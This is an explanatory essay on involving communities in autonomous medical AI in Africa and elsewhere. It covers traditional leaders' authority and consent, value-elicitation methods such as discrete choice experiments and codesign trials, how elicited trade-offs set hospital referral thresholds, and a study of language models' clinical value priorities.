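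It is less clear how much say communities had. The chiefs met two months after the state imposed the rules, and much of their job was persuasion. Communities repeatedly offered volunteers who could be trained to carry out safe burials themselves, but the international responders ignored or rejected the offers. It is also hard to tell how much the gentler rules helped end the epidemic, because treatment beds, testing and contact tracing expanded in the same months.

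Still, the revised rules separated the one thing safety required from everything else about a funeral. A team introducing medical AI can do the same with its own rules. It can tell leaders that a convulsing child must always be referred urgently, and let them and families decide who travels with the child and who breaks the news at home.

### Chiefs who fine women for home births

Leaders who support a health programme can also push it too hard. Chiefs in parts of Malawi have made by-laws that require women to give birth in a health facility and fine those who don't. Residents quoted in *Exploring community support on safe motherhood* said the fine in Lilongwe district was a goat or its price. One said people could hardly afford either and so were "forced to go to the hospital".

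The chiefs had a serious reason for the by-laws, since Malawi recorded 984 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births in 2004. *A qualitative analysis of men's involvement in maternal and child health* credits the by-laws with raising the number of births in health facilities, comparing a share of 91% in Ntcheu district in 2016 with 37% in 2004. But the earlier figure is for the whole Central Region, and over those years Malawi also built homes near health facilities where women could wait for labour to begin, so the comparison can't show how much the fines achieved. The fines also fall hardest on women who live far away or whose labour is quick, and a mother who fears a fine may hesitate to bring a baby born at home to a health facility.

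These by-laws have no official force. *Community bylaws concerning sexual and reproductive health and rights in Machinga District* explains that only district councils can make by-laws under Malawi's Local Government Act, although chiefs often write their own with support from charities. The by-laws' lack of official force is little help to a woman whose chief also settles her family's disputes.

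Some Ghanaian chiefs set a similar penalty, a sheep, for families who refused a midwife. *Is there any role for community involvement* says communities cooperated so well that nobody had to pay. But a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, so the absence of fines is poor evidence that women chose freely.

Medical AI could make this kind of pressure easier to apply. Software that refers patients also records who did not go, so a chief who wanted to enforce its advice would have a list of names. If the software is autonomous, a mistaken referral might become a village order before any health professional has looked at it. A project should agree with leaders at the start that nobody will be punished for ignoring the software, and should never show them who did.

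### Who is missing when leaders speak

Even a leader who doesn't want to coerce anyone may misjudge what people want. Ogunrin (2026), in *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model*, asked people in a Yoruba community in south-west Nigeria how researchers should get consent to reuse stored blood samples. The four community leaders, three of them men, expected residents to want a say over later uses. They predicted the views of participants aged 18 to 30 fairly well, since this group wanted researchers to ask again each time, but 16 of 20 older adults were content to agree once and leave the rest to the researchers. The sample is small and the question was about research, but the result is a good reason not to let leaders answer for everybody.

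Women are the group most obviously left out. The usual entry process at Navrongo seldom reached them, although mothers would be deciding about children with severe malaria. The malaria team therefore added seven meetings with women's groups to its five large durbars. *Aligning Community Engagement With Traditional Authority Structures in Global Health Research* (Tindana, Rozmovits and colleagues) concludes that traditional practices alone may not deal with inequities between men and women, even in communities that seem small and homogeneous.

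In the same part of Ghana, this inequality affects who gets care. Extended families live in compounds, usually headed by the oldest man. Ngom, Debpuur and colleagues found in *Gate-Keeping and Women's Health Seeking Behaviour in Navrongo, Northern Ghana* that compound heads and husbands keep women from getting prompt modern health care, which lowers children's chances of survival. Compound heads do so for spiritual reasons and husbands for economic ones. Even if software correctly refers a sick child, the mother may still have to wait for permission to go. A project could ask compound heads to approve all urgent journeys in advance, and pay the fare so that husbands have less reason to object.

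Public meetings also reach only a small share of the population directly, even when they draw crowds. Twenty durbars of 50 to 100 people each make 1,000 to 2,000 attendances, in districts with a population of 165,000. That is about 1%, or less if some people went more than once. Others hear what was said mostly from people who attended.

Consultation can easily leave out migrants and minorities. The heart disease study at Navrongo took only people who had lived in the area for at least ten years and spoke one of three local languages. Those criteria suit a study of genes, but a medical project that used them to choose whom to consult would never hear from a family that arrived last year, and the local chief may not think of that family as his people.

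Hearing from these groups requires separate meetings. Ogunrin held discussions with four or six people at a time, separating men from women and young people from their elders. CAPRISA, an AIDS research institute in South Africa, arranges separate discussions for groups such as women and young people so that they can raise concerns they would not raise in a larger meeting. The team may have to find migrants through clinic registers, markets and employers, and use an interpreter who does not work for the chief. It can then compare the people it has met with the census, by sex, age, language and length of residence, to see who is missing. If the groups disagree, the team should report the disagreement, because averaging their views would hide the smaller groups again.

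### Permission at one level, refusal at another

Target Malaria, a research consortium led by Imperial College London and funded largely by the Gates Foundation, develops genetically modified mosquitoes to fight malaria. It had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and first released modified mosquitoes there in 2019. In July 2025 the national biosafety and environmental agencies approved another small release. The health research ethics committee also approved it, and Target Malaria says the communities at its field sites did too.

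The team released the mosquitoes on 11 August in the village of Souroukoudingan. The authorities sealed the project's mosquito facilities on 18 August, according to APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project*. Four days later the government formally shut the project down across the country and said it would destroy the remaining samples.

The reasons for the decision are disputed. Semafor links it to anti-Western feeling under the military government, and reports that campaigners had called the project a danger to the country's health sovereignty. In a press release, the African Centre for Biodiversity (2025), which opposed the project, alleged that the project had used intimidation and false promises to get consent. If that is true, the villages' agreement meant little. Both accusations come from parties to the dispute. But even if every villager had agreed freely, they had no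 power to stop a ministry in Ouagadougou.

People with less authority than a village leader can also object. In northern Tanzania, researchers arranged through a village chair to interview a 19-year-old milk trader at his family's home. The trader had agreed, and the chair came along. Halfway through, the trader's father interrupted, furious that nobody had asked him. *One Health Research in Northern Tanzania* notes that the chair's presence made no difference.

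| Where | Who had agreed | Who objected |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Nigeria, 2003 | The federal government and UN agencies | State governors and a religious council |
| Northern Tanzania | The village chair and the young man himself | His father |
| Burkina Faso, 2025 | Two national agencies, an ethics committee and, by the project's account, the villages | The national government |

A project should start by listing everyone who could stop it, from the ministry to the head of a household, and speak to each of them about what they can decide. A chief cannot protect the project from a change in national policy, and a household can refuse it even if a minister has approved it. The project also needs a plan for a sudden halt, because clinic staff may have to treat patients without the software the next morning.

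A village has to decide as a group whether to allow a mosquito release, because the mosquitoes fly and mate around the homes of people who objected as well as those who agreed. Clinic software differs because it treats one patient at a time, so individuals can still refuse it after their leaders have said yes.

### Healers as partners in referral

Patients often see a healer before they see a nurse. Krah, de Kruijf and Ragno (2017), in *Integrating Traditional Healers into the Health Care System*, report that 80% of Ghanaians rely on traditional medicine for primary care, though this round figure probably includes many people who also use clinics. They argue that linking the two systems would help community health care reach more people and improve its results, if healers and clinic staff trust each other.

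Some families want an explanation of illness that clinics do not offer. Many people in northern Nigeria believed that a powerful female spirit caused polio, and doubted that a few drops of vaccine could replace a healer's rituals. Software that asks only about symptoms and medicines would miss such beliefs. It might also fail to record that a feverish child has already spent three days with a healer, or what herbs she has taken.

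A workable arrangement would begin with the healer sending patients to the clinic immediately if they show one of a few danger signs, such as convulsions or, in children, being unable to drink. In return, the nurse tells the healer what happened, if the family agrees, and asks about earlier treatment without scolding anyone. Rituals that neither delay care nor cause harm can continue, as prayers did at Ebola burials.

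Partnering with a healer carries risks. If he earns money from a patient, he has a reason to keep her instead of referring her, and families may think the clinic approves of everything else he sells. To check whether he is holding patients back, the project can record how many of the patients he refers reach the clinic and how many days after falling ill they arrive.

### What a leader may decide, and what belongs to the patient

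Leaders have a fair claim to decide how a project is run in their community, since they know when people are harvesting or in mourning and where women will feel able to talk. They do not have a fair claim to decide anyone's medical treatment.

| Matter | A leader may | No leader may |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Grant, delay or refuse permission for the project to hold meetings and work in the community | Enrol anyone, or agree to care on a patient's behalf |
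| Timing | Choose dates that avoid funerals, harvests and market days | Make a patient wait for urgent care |
| Meeting places | Choose the site of a public meeting and the order of speakers | Sit in on a consultation, or choose which women attend the women's meeting |
| Advice | Recommend the system in public, or criticise it | Punish people for using or refusing it, or see who did |

This boundary also has support outside the West. "The Oba does not give consent for the people," one elder told Ogunrin, referring to the community's ruler. Three of the four leaders he interviewed took that view, as did 24 of the 30 Nigerian researchers and most of the younger participants. Only a minority of the older adults agreed, so a project should expect some people to treat the chief's yes as their own. Staff still need to ask each of them in private. The argument that a family has authority independent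 of the patient's consent does not give the chief that authority either, because he is usually not related to her.

The hardest case is a chief who refuses to let the team into his village. A research team can go elsewhere, although villagers who wanted to take part lose their chance. But a public clinic serves several villages, and one chief's objection can't reasonably decide what the others get. The team introducing the software should find out what he objects to and whether it can change that, and hold no meetings in his village in the meantime. A woman who walks from his village to the clinic should still be able to choose the software or ask to see the nurse without it.

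## Asking people what they want from the system

Chiefs and elders may decide when a team visits, but patients and their families live with the software's mistakes, so the team has to ask them directly. Value elicitation is any method for finding out what people want from a system and what they would give up to get it. Almost everyone wants care that is accurate, cheap and kind, so a team learns little by asking whether they do. Learning what trade-offs people would accept is harder but more useful, such as how many unnecessary trips to hospital they would accept to avoid one missed case of severe malaria.

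### Workshops and interviews

Open conversation is the best way to start, because at that point the team doesn't know what to ask about. For *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) held eight workshops with 108 Latin Americans in Peru, Argentina and Britain. They mostly kept lay people apart from doctors and other professionals, because patients might not speak freely in front of them. Small groups received line drawings of people talking and made up a story about the health problem in the picture. Participants could draw on their own experience without revealing it, and they didn't need to read well. The groups then talked to a chatbot that the researchers had set up to play a character from each story, and discussed what such software should and should not do.

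In their stories, participants raised issues that someone writing a questionnaire in London could easily have missed. A participant in Lima said that clinics won't see older people who come without their adult children. One in Huancayo, in the Andes, said that women move in with in-laws who see no need for them to give birth in a health centre. Peters and colleagues concluded that patient and family often decide together, so a chatbot designed for one user may be advising several people.

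Participants hoped that a chatbot could help people in remote places and answer questions between appointments. They feared that it would replace contact with doctors or push products. Some insisted that it should never diagnose or prescribe, which would rule out most autonomous medical AI. But the researchers illustrate this view with a remark by a professional in Córdoba, and doctors have their own reasons to keep those tasks for themselves. The workshops cannot show how many patients agree, or whether they would still object if the nearest doctor were a day's journey away.

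*Using human-centered design to shape locally relevant AI in health care* (Wanjiru and Newton, 2025) describes workshops in three Kenyan counties where nurses helped write realistic cases, such as choosing a laboratory test when working alone. The health organisation PATH then tested five large language models on the cases. Developers can learn from this work what nurses need to know, but not what their patients would give up.

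### Reactions to written scenarios

Many people have never used medical AI, and a concrete example gives them something to judge. *Nteasee* (Asiedu, Kauer and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google researchers, surveyed 672 people online in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa. Respondents read a patient's question and a chatbot's reply, imagined that they were the patient, and said what they would do next. They then saw versions that took account of the patient's location, gender and religion. Of the respondents, 54% found the local details helpful, and 45% found the additions about gender and religion very helpful.

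This method is quick. Each person took about 30 minutes, and the whole survey took eight days. But it measures how convincing an answer is, not how good it is. For example, 61% of respondents rated the chatbot's reply as fully accurate, although they had no medical expertise to judge it with.

When the survey also asked general questions about AI in health, between 74% and 78% of respondents said they were likely to trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% saw benefits for their country. The 50 experts in health, policy and AI whom the researchers interviewed were less positive, and talked much more about mistrust, colonial history and bias. Asiedu and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not assume that the public shares experts' worries.

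That is a good reason not to let experts answer for patients, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Among the public respondents, 47% were at least moderately concerned about AI in health, and 66% thought AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense. The methods also differed, since experts had 90 minutes or more to voice misgivings while the public mostly ticked boxes. The survey was open only to people who had finished secondary school, read complex English very well and already knew something about AI. About 87% of them were under 40, so their answers are weak evidence of what a grandmother in a village without internet access would say.

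### How a discrete choice experiment works

People who rate features one at a time can say that all of them are very important. A discrete choice experiment prevents this by making them choose repeatedly between described options, so that researchers can estimate the weight they give each feature. Lungu, Obse and colleagues (2018), in *What influences where they seek care?*, used one to study how carers in three slums of Lilongwe, Malawi, choose a clinic for a sick child under five. They worked as follows:

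1. They chose the attributes, which are the features that vary between options. Eight focus groups with carers and eleven interviews with health workers and policymakers led them to six: walking time, stocks of medicines and supplies, waiting time, staff attitude, how thoroughly staff examine the child, and cost.
2. They gave each attribute two or three levels. Waiting time could be 2, 3½ or 5 hours, for instance, and a visit could be free or cost 600 or 1,700 kwacha.
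3. They built the choice sets, which are the groups of options that people choose between. Four attributes with three levels and two with two levels make 3⁴ × 2² = 324 possible clinics. Nobody could compare them all, so a computer program selected nine pairs that would give the most information about each attribute's separate effect.
4. Interviewers visited carers at home, showed them each pair in pictures by a local artist, and asked which clinic they would choose for a sick child. They explained that the prices on the cards did not mean that clinics planned to charge fees. The analysis covered 301 carers.

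The attributes have to come from the place being studied. A British experiment with parents and health workers, *What matters when managing childhood fever in the emergency department?*, included painful tests and the likelihood of receiving antibiotics, but not whether the hospital had any medicines, which turned out to matter most in Lilongwe.

The last step is to turn choices into weights. The usual model assumes that each option has a value to the person choosing, which is the sum of its attributes, each multiplied by a weight:

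V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be the waiting time in hours and β₁ the weight of one more hour, which is negative if people dislike waiting. People don't always choose the option with the higher V, because they also care about things that aren't on the card and sometimes make mistakes. The model therefore adds a random term to each option's value. If these terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the probability of choosing A over B is

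P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

In the logit model, the probability that a person chooses option A over option B is 50% when the two are equally good, and it approaches 100% as A gets better. A computer finds the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Lungu and colleagues used a "mixed" logit, which lets the weights differ from person to person.

In their results, having medicines and supplies had a weight of 0.842 and a thorough examination had a weight of 0.479. Dividing each weight by the weight on cost gives what people would pay for that feature, which was 3,698 kwacha (about $11) for medicines and supplies and 2,049 kwacha for the examination. The ranking is more believable than the amounts, because no card showed a price above 1,700 kwacha and 3,698 kwacha is over a quarter of a month's income for the poorest third of the carers. Walking time had no statistically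 significant effect, but the longest walk on the cards was an hour and a half, so a team working in the mountains should not rely on that result.

### Illustrative example: which feverish children go to hospital

Suppose that autonomous software decides which feverish children to send to hospital. All the numbers here are invented. The cards have two attributes, each counted per 1,000 feverish children, and one card offers this choice:

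| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases missed | 2 | 6 |
| Needless trips to hospital | 100 | 40 |

In a village on a good road, the estimated weights are −0.40 for each missed serious case and −0.02 for each needless trip. Since 0.40 / 0.02 = 20, people there count one missed case as heavily as 20 needless trips. For assistant A, V = (2 × −0.40) + (100 × −0.02) = −2.8. For B it is (6 × −0.40) + (40 × −0.02) = −3.2. The difference is 0.4, so the model predicts that 60% of people will choose A.

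In a village without a road, each needless trip has a weight of −0.05 because it costs a family far more. The weight on missed cases is the same, so the ratio falls to 8. V is now −5.8 for A and −4.4 for B, and only 20% choose A. Choosing A over B means 60 more needless trips to avoid four missed cases, or 15 trips per case. That is acceptable at a ratio of 20 but too many at a ratio of 8, so the two villages prefer different software.

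Pooling the villages hides this. The figures below use a simple average of the trip weights. A model fitted to all the answers together would give a slightly different figure, also in between.

| Who answers | Weight per needless trip | Needless trips that count as much as one missed case | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village with a road | −0.02 | 20 | 60% |
| Village without a road | −0.05 | 8 | 20% |
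| Both, in equal numbers | −0.035 | 11 | 38% |
| Both, nine-tenths from the village with a road | −0.023 | 17 | 55% |

If the team interviewed equal numbers of people from each village, it would install B everywhere, even though most people in the village with a road prefer A. If it interviewed mostly people who were easy to reach by car, it would install A everywhere, even though four in five people in the other village prefer B.

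The same thing can happen within one village. Suppose that in the village with a road, women give a missed case a weight of −0.60 and men give it −0.20, while both give a needless trip −0.02. The ratio of the two weights is 30 for women and 10 for men. Averaging these ratios gives the village's figure of 20, which describes neither group.

To find such differences, a team has to interview enough people in each group and estimate each group's weights separately. Lungu and colleagues, for example, fitted a second model that let the weights vary by slum. A common rule of thumb sets the minimum number of people at 500 times the largest number of levels, divided by the number of questions times the number of options in each. With three levels, nine questions and two options, that is 84 people per group, or 336 for men and women in each of two villages.

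The team should also compare groups by the ratios between their weights, rather than by the raw weights. People who find the cards confusing choose more randomly, which shrinks all their weights towards zero, so they can seem to care less about everything. Dividing one weight by another removes this effect. A developer can later use the ratio to set the referral threshold, the estimated risk of serious illness above which the system sends a patient to hospital.

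### What choice experiments have found about medical AI

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 studies that used choice experiments to ask about AI in health care. Effectiveness ranked first in 17 of the 30 uses of AI that the studies covered. Only two of the studies came from Africa, and neither ranked effectiveness first. Clinicians in Ghana cared most about how they would interact with the tool and least about its effectiveness. South Africans put the most weight on explanations, but effectiveness was not among the attributes they were offered, so the experiment could not measure how much they valued it.

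Some of the studies bear on autonomy. For *Preferences of Patients With Tuberculosis for AI-Assisted Remote Health Management*, Xu, Fu and Wang (2025) surveyed 203 patients in Hubei, China. According to Zhang and colleagues, the results imply that patients would pay 23 yuan (about $3) more for a service that combined AI with a physician than for AI alone.

The lack of African studies does not mean the method is impractical in Africa. In *Moving Toward Patient-Centered Care in Africa*, Larson, Vail and colleagues (2015) asked 3,003 women in rural Tanzania eight questions each about where they would prefer to give birth.

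### Deliberating panels

Unlike a survey, a citizens' jury gives a small group time to hear evidence, question specialists and argue before voting. In 2019, Sabine van der Veer of the University of Manchester and her colleagues ran two such juries in England, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to transplant patients. For screening job applicants and dealing with minor offenders, they gave explanations at least as much weight as accuracy.

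A panel can show which arguments change people's minds, and it is the best of these methods for a question that people have never considered. But eighteen people cannot represent a district, and few farmers can spare five days unless the team pays them. In a village, those who usually keep quiet in public may also keep quiet on the panel. Private votes before and after the discussion would help show whether members changed their minds or just deferred to an elder.

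### Joint design and the P&P Care trial

In codesign, community members help make the system as well as comment on it. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what is probably the largest trial of a codesigned medical chatbot. The chatbot, P&P Care, takes a patient's history in conversation and suggests possible diagnoses and tests.

The team began in Beijing with 12 patients, 8 family carers and 16 community health workers. Researchers and community members swapped roles. Researchers tried to use existing chatbots as a patient with little schooling might, while patients criticised designs as if they were researchers. Older people said they didn't know how to start a conversation, so the team made video lessons of 30 seconds or less. In a first pilot, 12 of 20 patients preferred speaking to typing, so the team added speech recognition.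 In the mountains of Sichuan and Chongqing, only 4 of 10 pilot users completed a consultation, so the engineers made the chatbot work with a poor connection.

The trial then enrolled people in 11 provinces and analysed results for 2,113 of them. Everyone used P&P Care, and a random half had access to the lessons first. Assessors read the conversations without knowing who had access to the lessons, and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with access to the lessons and 2.34 without.

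The trial therefore tested the lessons and not joint design, which would have required a group using a chatbot that engineers had made without the community. The team's essay, *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, nevertheless credits the "co-designed system" with the improvement. Li and colleagues also found that P&P Care scored higher than 110 recorded consultations at ordinary clinics, but they had not assigned those patients at random. The trial also did not measure whether anyone's health improved.

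The lessons also helped rural people less, raising their scores by 0.53 points compared with 0.73 in cities. Differences in who watched the lessons may explain the gap, but Li and colleagues could not check this. The gap may also exist because the team did its early design work in Beijing, though nobody has tested this.

### What a model learns from past consultations

The same research group considered skipping the workshops for PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, and training it on recordings of local doctors and patients instead. According to the group's essay *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, a community health worker warned that if they trained it on old conversations, "you will just teach it our old problems".

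Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They further trained a copy of the jointly designed model on 515 recorded consultations from clinics in 11 provinces. Both versions then interviewed 300 simulated patients. Experts who did not know which version they were judging gave the original 4.67 out of 5 for diagnosis and the copy 2.47. The copy offered no diagnosis in 30% of cases and suggested no tests in 39%. It also reproduced the doctors' unfriendly tone.

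Both versions came out of joint design, so the experiment does not compare joint design with ordinary design either. Some of the copy's faults may come from the recordings rather than the doctors. For example, the copy often left out the patient's age and sex, which a doctor can roughly see without asking. But the experiment shows that local data can make a system worse.

The same danger applies to values. Records of who went to hospital reflect what families could afford as well as what they wanted. A model trained on these records could learn that poor families seldom go to hospital and stop recommending it to them.

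### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it yields | What it costs | What it misses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and workshops | A list of what matters, with reasons | About a day per group, plus weeks of analysis | How much each thing matters, and to how many people | Peters and colleagues |
| Written scenarios | Reactions to a specific answer or design | About 30 minutes per person | Whether the answer is medically right; views of people who can't read the text | Asiedu and colleagues |
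| Discrete choice experiment | Weights and trade-offs for each group | Preparatory interviews, then hundreds of people and a statistician | Anything not on the cards; reasons | Lungu and colleagues |
| Deliberating panel | Informed judgments and the arguments behind them | Several days per member | The views of people who haven't heard the evidence | Van der Veer and colleagues |
| Joint design | Changes to the system itself | Months of work with the same people | Whether other communities would want the same changes | Li and colleagues |

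A team with enough money can use several of these methods in turn. Workshops identify the attributes, a choice experiment estimates their weights, and a panel can discuss what to do where groups disagree. A small project can still show the card with assistants A and B to 30 people in each village and let them answer in private. Thirty people are too few to estimate weights precisely, but their answers would probably reveal a gap as wide as the one between 60% and 20%.

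### How the answers can mislead

**Politeness to outsiders.** People often tell visitors what they think the visitors want to hear. In a Bangalore experiment reported in 2012, Nicola Dell and colleagues showed people two identical pieces of technology and said that the interviewer had developed one of them. People were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the interviewer's, and about five times as likely when the interviewer was a foreigner with a translator. A team can suspect this bias when praise hardly varies or when answers change with who is asking. When Asiedu and colleagues described a health data project as international to some respondents and as local to others, 56% of the first group and 46% of the second had high privacy concerns. To reduce and detect the bias, a team can use interviewers with no stake in the product and include a deliberately poor version of it. If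 people praise the poor version too, their praise for the real one is weak evidence that they like it.

**Hypothetical answers.** People can choose a hospital on a card without paying for the trip. In Papua New Guinea, *The Choice of Healthcare Providers for Febrile Children* recorded what families had done about 257 children with fever. Most often, families first treated the child themselves (41%). About a fifth went to a health centre first and nobody went to a hospital. The Malawian cards did not offer staying at home, because the researchers had asked carers to imagine an illness that needed care. Stated choices may be unreliable if they don't match clinic records, or if families offer to pay more than they have. None of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed checked its results against real behaviour. The simplest check is to add "stay at home" to every card and ask what the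 family did the last time a child had a fever. A mismatch does not prove that people were insincere, since they may have wanted to go but had no money for the fare.

A sample can misrepresent a community because the people who are easiest to reach often like technology more than their neighbours do. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, an international survey, 80% of self-described AI experts felt positive about hospitals that use AI, compared with 46% of people who knew nothing about it. Overall, 62% felt positive, with women slightly less so (60%) than men (64%). One warning sign is a sample that is younger, richer, better educated or more male than the local population recorded in the census. Another is that the answers come from people who work for the project. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western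 Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with developers and subject experts from eight AI projects. The interviews were a sensible way to find out how the projects were built, but they cannot replace asking the roughly 350,000 women who use one of those projects, a health messaging service.

People who have had little for a long time may stop wanting more, an effect known as adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen pointed to a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum met badly malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who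 had not thought of themselves as malnourished until a government programme taught them about their situation. They then demanded clean water and visits from a health worker.

A sensible response to hardship is different. In the village without a road, people put a heavy weight on avoiding needless trips because the trips really are expensive, and the software should take that seriously. A low weight on missed cases would be more worrying, because it could mean that people have come to regard the deaths of children as normal. To tell the two apart, the team can add cards on which transport is free and somebody looks after the other children. If people then choose the assistant that misses fewer cases, the expense or the lack of childcare was holding them back. If they don't, they may have given up hope of better care or have good reason to distrust the hospital, and the team should ask which.

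Critics object that outsiders can use the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss any answer they dislike. The philosophers Uma Narayan and Serene Khader argue that women who seem to accept poor treatment are often making the best bargain available and know it. Elster himself distinguished people whose wishes shrink without their noticing from those who deliberately adjust their wishes to what is possible. An interviewer can't easily tell which has happened, so one who suspects an adaptive preference has reason to give people more information and ask them again. This is in effect what happened in Andhra Pradesh, where the women themselves changed their demands.

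## Turning people's answers into goals and thresholds

Once people in a village have said how many needless trips to hospital they would accept to avoid one missed case, the team can calculate a referral threshold from their answer. Software that decides on referrals has a threshold even if nobody chose it deliberately, so a developer who keeps the default setting makes the same kind of judgment without asking anyone. For example, referring a child only when serious illness is more likely than not treats a missed case as no worse than a needless trip, and few parents would agree. A policy of referring every child with a fever ignores the burden of the trip.

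### From a trade-off to a referral threshold

Suppose p is the probability that a feverish child is seriously ill, M is the loss from a missed case and N is the loss from a needless trip. Keeping the child at home has an expected loss of p × M. Sending the child has an expected loss of (1 − p) × N, because the trip is needless only if the child turns out not to be seriously ill. The software should therefore refer when

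p × M > (1 − p) × N.

Adding p × N to both sides gives p × (M + N) > N, so the referral threshold is

N / (M + N).

Only the ratio of M to N matters, and the team can estimate it from the choice cards without stating either loss in money. Anyone who knows the price of a trip can still work out the implied amount.

Medical statisticians use the same rule. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies he thinks a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does a similar calculation in reverse. If a missed cancer is four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

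In the invented example of the two villages, people in the village with a road counted one missed case as heavily as 20 needless trips, while people in the village without a road counted it as heavily as 8. Suppose a child in each village has a 7% risk of serious illness.

| | Village with a road | Village without a road |
|---|---|---|
| M/N | 20 | 8 |
| Referral threshold | 1/21 = 4.8% | 1/9 = 11.1% |
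| Expected loss if the child stays, counted in needless trips | 0.07 × 20 = 1.40 | 0.07 × 8 = 0.56 |
| Expected loss if the child goes | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| What the software does | Refers the child | Keeps the child at home |

Of 100 children at this level of risk, 7 are seriously ill and 93 are not. Referring them all means about 13 needless trips for each serious case, which is acceptable in the first village but too many in the second. Under the second village's threshold, all 100 stay home, including the 7 who are seriously ill. The team should tell people this before it installs the threshold, because some may want to change their answers.

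The rule depends on accurate risk estimates. If the model gives a risk of 7%, about 7 in 100 such children in this district should be seriously ill, but a model trained on city hospital patients may be badly wrong about village children. The usual alternative, referring children based on the danger signs the WHO recommends, is not very reliable either. *Risk stratification of childhood infection using host markers*, a study of feverish children in Asia, notes that these signs miss some severe cases and flag some mild ones, and that observers often disagree about whether a sign is present.

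M also depends on the hospital. If it has no oxygen or antibiotics, a child loses less by not going. A seriously ill child also has to make the trip, so M should be the benefit of treatment minus the burden of the trip. The choice cards need to make this clear, or families may leave it out.

### A value or a missing road?

The two villages gave a missed case the same weight and differed only in how much they minded the trip. The 11.1% threshold therefore doesn't mean parents without a road care less about their children. If a project provided a vehicle that made the trip as easy as in the other village, the threshold would fall to 4.8% without anyone's values changing.

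This is a reason to be uneasy about writing 11.1% into the software. A child at 7% risk would lose a referral because of where he lives, and the software would present the decision not to refer him as medical advice. After a year, the records would show few referrals from the village, which could make an ambulance look unnecessary.

But using 4.8% everywhere would be worse if nothing else changed. It would send families on journeys they have said are not worth it, and those who travelled unnecessarily might ignore the next referral. *Risk stratification of childhood infection using host markers* describes how geography, climate, money and weak referral services complicate these decisions in rural areas. The local threshold is defensible while there is no road, but the team should treat it as temporary.

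Transport may be the better answer. Suppose a return trip costs $15. Taking 100 children, each with a 7% risk of serious illness, to hospital would cost $1,500, or about $214 for each seriously ill child who gets there. Whether that is good value depends on what the hospital can do and what else the money could buy, but a health ministry can at least make that decision openly.

A vehicle doesn't replace lost wages or look after the other children, so it might close only part of the gap. The cards with free transport and childcare, which help detect adaptive preferences, can also show how much of the gap those two explain. The team can then record both the threshold in use and the one people would choose if the trip were easy. Children whose risk falls between the two thresholds are the ones who stay at home because the trip is hard.

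### The values already in a language model

Unlike a rule with a written threshold, a large language model usually has no setting that anyone can inspect, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its recommendations. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* using VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 clinical dilemmas in which both options are medically reasonable. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient against his will. Holding him promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence but violates autonomy and justice.

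The researchers put each dilemma to 12 language models ten times and to 25 US-based physicians once. They tagged each option +1 for every principle it promotes, −1 for every principle it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second option's tags from the first's gives four differences, Δ, one for each principle. They then fitted a logit model like the one for choice experiments:

log(q / (1 − q)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

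Here q is the share of answers that favour the first option, and the weights w show how strongly each principle influences the choices. A last step converts the weights into percentages that add up to 100%.

The models rarely changed their answers. Eleven of the 12 gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided the physicians. When the researchers removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one option.

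A good doctor would probably also give the same answer twice, but consistency becomes a problem when a whole district uses one model. Patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities and can ask for a second opinion, whereas a single model applies the same priorities to everyone. Chandak and colleagues found that the models typically discussed values on both sides before deciding, so a reader could easily miss that a model's preference was fixed.

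Eight of the 12 models had priorities within the range the researchers set, which covers the 95% of physicians closest to the group's average. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. A second statistical method flagged several more models. The range may also be too wide, because 50 single answers give only a rough estimate of one physician's priorities, and that imprecision widens the range.

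The tags are another weakness. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new tags, the ranking of models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same, but only six of the 12 models kept the same top principle. The study is therefore better evidence about which models resemble these physicians than about which principle a given model puts first.

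Only physicians working in the United States set the range, and no patients took part. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, and the cases were in English. For a clinic in Rwanda, a model "within the physicians' range" is one whose priorities resemble those of some American doctors. A team could ask local clinicians and patients to judge dilemmas about flooded roads and shared phones, then give the same dilemmas to the exact version of the model it plans to install. It would also have to rethink the tags. If a grandmother decides for the household, the team may be able to use the four principles to tag a violation of the patient's autonomy, but it would have no tag for the family's own authority.

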